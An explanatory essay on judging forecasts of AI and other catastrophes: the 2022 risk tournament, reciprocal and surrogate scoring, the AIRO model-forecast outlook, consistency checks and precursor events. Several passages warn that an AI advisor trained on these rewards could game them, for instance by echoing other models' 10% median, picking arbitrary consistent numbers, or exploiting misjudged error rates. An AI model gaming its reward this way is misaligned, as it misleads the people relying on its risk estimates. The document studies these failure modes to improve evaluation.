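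The experts were an unusual group of volunteers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. Another reader noted that in a separate survey of the public, people asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, stated risks about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament had not tested it.

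### Did the more accurate forecasters see more danger?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Their forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

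The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The test may also have been poorly suited to this purpose. A rule that assumed no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions favor people who expect little to happen, as does any short record with few events.

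Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had most underestimated the pace over the previous 18 months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

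The experts' higher forecasts for the benchmark results can explain only a small part of the gap between their risk estimates and the superforecasters', though they look like a reason to prefer the experts' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, roughly what superforecasters gave the benchmark results, should put the risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. Someone who gives it a 25% chance, roughly what the tournament's experts gave those results, should put the risk at 2%. The gap on AI extinction was nearly eightfold, so most of the disagreement is probably about what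 highly capable AI would do, and the benchmark results give little evidence about that.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. The organizer splits the forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If that median is M and a forecaster states x, the penalty is (x − M)², so forecasters do best by reporting the value they expect M to have.

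*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewarding forecasters for matching each other can still produce honest work. In its example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. All three outcomes are stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

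Their experiment used ten questions that resolved within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations of the no-incentive group's errors.

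| | Central estimates | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Match the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Match the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome. On the percentiles it did significantly worse (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret because it rewards ranges that are too narrow. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five percentiles and the outcome, and this sum is smallest on average if a forecaster gives the same number five times.

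Lehmann raises the more basic problem that the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict. The superforecasters on the panel were competing to match the real outcomes, and participants had good reason to think the panel knew more than they did, so the experiment shows that people work hard to match a reliable guide to the truth. In a second study, Karger and colleagues did ask two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

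The 2022 tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

The result may mean that people who understand the other side's arguments end up less worried, or only that people with unusual opinions are bad at guessing typical ones. Many people assume that others think as they do. An expert who does so and puts the risk at 32% would guess far too high for a group whose median is 6%, even if 32% were correct.

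### When everyone makes the same mistake

Karger and colleagues justify reciprocal scoring with a model in which each forecaster receives an independent signal centered on the truth. Suppose instead that every signal contains the same error b, because all the forecasters have read the same mistaken report. Every forecast and the median then shift by b. Each forecast stays the same distance from the median, so the forecasters earn what they would have earned without the error, however large b is.

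The method can also discourage people from using what they alone know. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But a person who finds it would have to persuade about half the team to move the median, and the tournament's participants seldom persuaded anyone.

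Published medians make the problem worse because they are an obvious guess at what other people will say, and language models' training data includes many of them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question came word for word from a survey of AI researchers.

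| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agree with one another far more than people do, and models released since March 2026 agree even more closely than older ones. Kauk doubts that their judgments are independent, and notes that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The cheapest models gave about 7% and the most expensive about 13%, so the models aren't simply repeating a memorized 10%. Still, an advisor rewarded for matching the other models' median could do well by saying 10% and ignoring the evidence.

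A standard formula shows how little a crowd of similar models can add. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the models' average forecast is only about as accurate as the average of two independent models. Errors from copies of a single model have a correlation close to 1, so averaging the copies is little more accurate than using one. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, but a developer could estimate it for everyday questions.

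Organizers who use reciprocal scoring can reduce these problems by choosing the reference group by its record on resolved questions, keeping its members anonymous and withholding published estimates. They can also mix in questions that will soon resolve, so that forecasters can't tell which forecasts will be scored against actual outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, could save a huge number of lives in expectation. In an experiment on unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

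These are good arguments for using the method with skilled people who care about the truth. Using it as a training reward for an AI advisor is much riskier, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Lehmann describes a related game, by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers were paid when their reports matched. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than workers who received a flat fee.

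### Correcting an imperfect signal

Sometimes a tester's record of what happened contains errors. A program that scans news reports for AI-assisted attacks, for example, will miss some and report others that didn't happen. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to grade forecasts against such a record without its errors biasing the scores.

Let m be the miss rate, the share of real events for which the signal stays silent, and f the false-positive rate, the share of non-events for which it goes off. S(x, 1) is the ordinary score for a forecast x if the event happens, and S(x, 0) the score if it doesn't. The surrogate score is

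$$\frac{(1-f)\,S(x,1)-m\,S(x,0)}{1-m-f}\ \text{ with a signal,}\qquad \frac{(1-m)\,S(x,0)-f\,S(x,1)}{1-m-f}\ \text{ without one.}$$

If the event happened, there is a signal with probability 1 − m and none with probability m. When we average the two scores with these weights, the S(x, 0) terms cancel, leaving S(x, 1). The same steps give S(x, 0) if the event didn't happen. The forecaster's expected score therefore equals the score the true outcome would have given, so a proper score stays proper.

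Suppose 100,000 cases have a base rate of 0.1%, and a signal detects every event but has a false-positive rate of 1%. There will be 100 real events and 999 false signals, or about ten false signals for every real one. A tester who treated the signals as the truth would reward a forecast of 1.1%, eleven times the real risk. For a forecast of 0.1%, the surrogate version of the Brier score adds a penalty of about one point for each case with a signal and subtracts about 0.01 points for each case without one. The total penalty is 99.9 points, the same as if the tester had scored the forecast against the true outcomes.

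The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. In a comparison of two forecasters on the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores grows by a factor of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)(1-m-f)^2},$$

where p is the base rate and q is the share of cases with a signal. The number of cases needed grows by the same factor. The table assumes the same signal as before.

| Base rate | False signals per real event | Best forecast without correction | Cases needed with correction, compared with true outcomes |
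|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.9% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1 | 2.0% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.0% | 102 times |

The tester also has to know the error rates very precisely. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. An advisor trained on the surrogate score can then learn to forecast 0.2% if the false-positive rate is really 1.1%, or zero if it is really 0.9%. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 cases in which someone has confirmed by other means that no event occurred.

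Liu and Chen estimate forecasters' unknown error rates from how often one, two or three of them report the same event. On data from real people, the resulting scores came close to the true Brier scores. The calculation assumes that forecasters err independently, but copies of an AI model don't. If three copies all raise the same false alarms, they never disagree. A tester who doesn't know the base rate would conclude that their signals are perfect and that the event happens 1.1% of the time.

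### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

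AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts, giving each model equal weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the results from 10 September alongside the expert panel's answers to similar questions. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population.

| | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
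|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so one extreme forecast can't move it far. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models roughly agreed, while Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any of theirs and closer to the human experts'. The median hides this disagreement and can't correct an error that three of the models share. A shared error is a real possibility because the models come from only two developers and the web contains many published risk estimates.

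The institute's main reason for trusting the forecasts is that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It says this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, but cautions that AIRO's forecasts are of a different kind. That caution is justified, because everyday questions rarely test whether a forecaster can distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance. The institute also describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people.

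AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. If the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 is at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high. Such conditional questions may be harder for AI systems. Alexander reports that the institute tested questions of this type about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026.

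Waiting won't settle whether AIRO or the experts are right. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, that will barely favor the lower figure, as with the two advisors who disagreed about the dam. Someone who started out undecided between 6% and 2% would end up only 51% confident in the 2% figure.

### Checking forecasts against the laws of probability

A tester can find some mistakes today by asking related questions and checking that the answers are consistent. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, and the chances that it happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checks like these for models whose answers people can't grade. They found that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse over time and then better again, even though a record can't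 get worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because only one candidate can win. On questions that later resolved, the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

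Simple bets of this kind are a weak test of forecasts about small risks. Suppose an advisor gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance of happening by 2030 but only a 0.01% chance by 2050. These forecasts clearly contradict each other, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, but a trader could make less than a tenth of a cent from the contradiction on a one-dollar bet. Tests of disaster forecasts should also look at the ratios between probabilities.

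AIRO's published figures pass the basic checks. The risk rises with time, and the risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes. A more demanding check is to work out the yearly risks they imply. If F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities of a catastrophe by two successive dates n years apart, the average yearly risk h between them satisfies

$$(1-h)^n=\frac{1-F_2}{1-F_1}.$$

| Period | AI | Any cause | Difference |
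|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.10% |

The yearly risk from AI jumps fourteenfold after the first 12 months. That could be reasonable if today's systems can't cause a catastrophe and those of 2029 can. The pattern in the last column, which covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else for which AI is not the immediate cause, is stranger. This risk rises sixfold in September 2027, then falls by almost half in 2031. AI could contribute indirectly to some of these disasters, and a slow disaster might not kill enough people within a year to count. The medians for the two questions may also come from different models, and subtracting one from the other can then produce a pattern that appears in no single model's forecasts. Repeating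 the calculation for each model would show whether this is the reason. If it isn't, the models probably output a tiny number whenever the deadline is close.

The weekly updates allow another test, which doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. A consistent forecaster can't expect its estimate to move in a known direction, because it should already have made the change. If AIRO's figures for 2030 are right, its forecast for the next 12 months should climb well above 0.01% before the end of the decade. If that forecast is still 0.01% in September 2027, 2028 and 2029, and nothing has happened to make AI safer, either the 12-month forecasts were too low or the 2030 forecast was too high.

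Consistent forecasts can all be wrong. If every yearly AI risk in the table were divided by 100, or doubled, the forecasts would still pass the same checks. An advisor that gives every catastrophe a probability of zero is also consistent. If a developer rewarded only consistency, the advisor could learn to choose any convenient number and calculate the rest from it. Consistency is more useful as a test of an advisor that has learned to forecast in some other way.

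### Smaller events that come sooner

Forecasters can also forecast precursors, events that should happen more often or earlier if a catastrophe is likely. The 2026 expert panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, a forecast that people can check within a few years.

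The check is informative only if people who disagree about the catastrophe also disagree about the precursor. Suppose someone worried about AI gives the precursor a 40% chance of happening by 2031 and a skeptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favors the worried forecaster by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the skeptic by 3 to 2. We would learn far more from either result than from the absence of a global catastrophe until 2050.

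Good precursors are hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes can do little to show who is right about extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked experts to diagram linked questions about AI risk, to find the ones whose answers would change people's estimates the most.

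*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* similarly linked the risk of an epidemic to AI capabilities. The median of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models reach several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers can measure whether a model has passed that test, and a developer could reward an advisor for predicting when one will. But the test result can't show whether the fivefold increase in risk is right. Checking that would require comparing the number of epidemics with and without such models, and there are too few epidemics to do so.

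Precursors can also change the risk they are used to estimate. Some members of the expert panel expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, an advisor could correctly forecast both a serious accident by 2031 and a low risk of catastrophe afterwards. A tester who treated the accident as proof of a high risk would then penalize a correct forecast.
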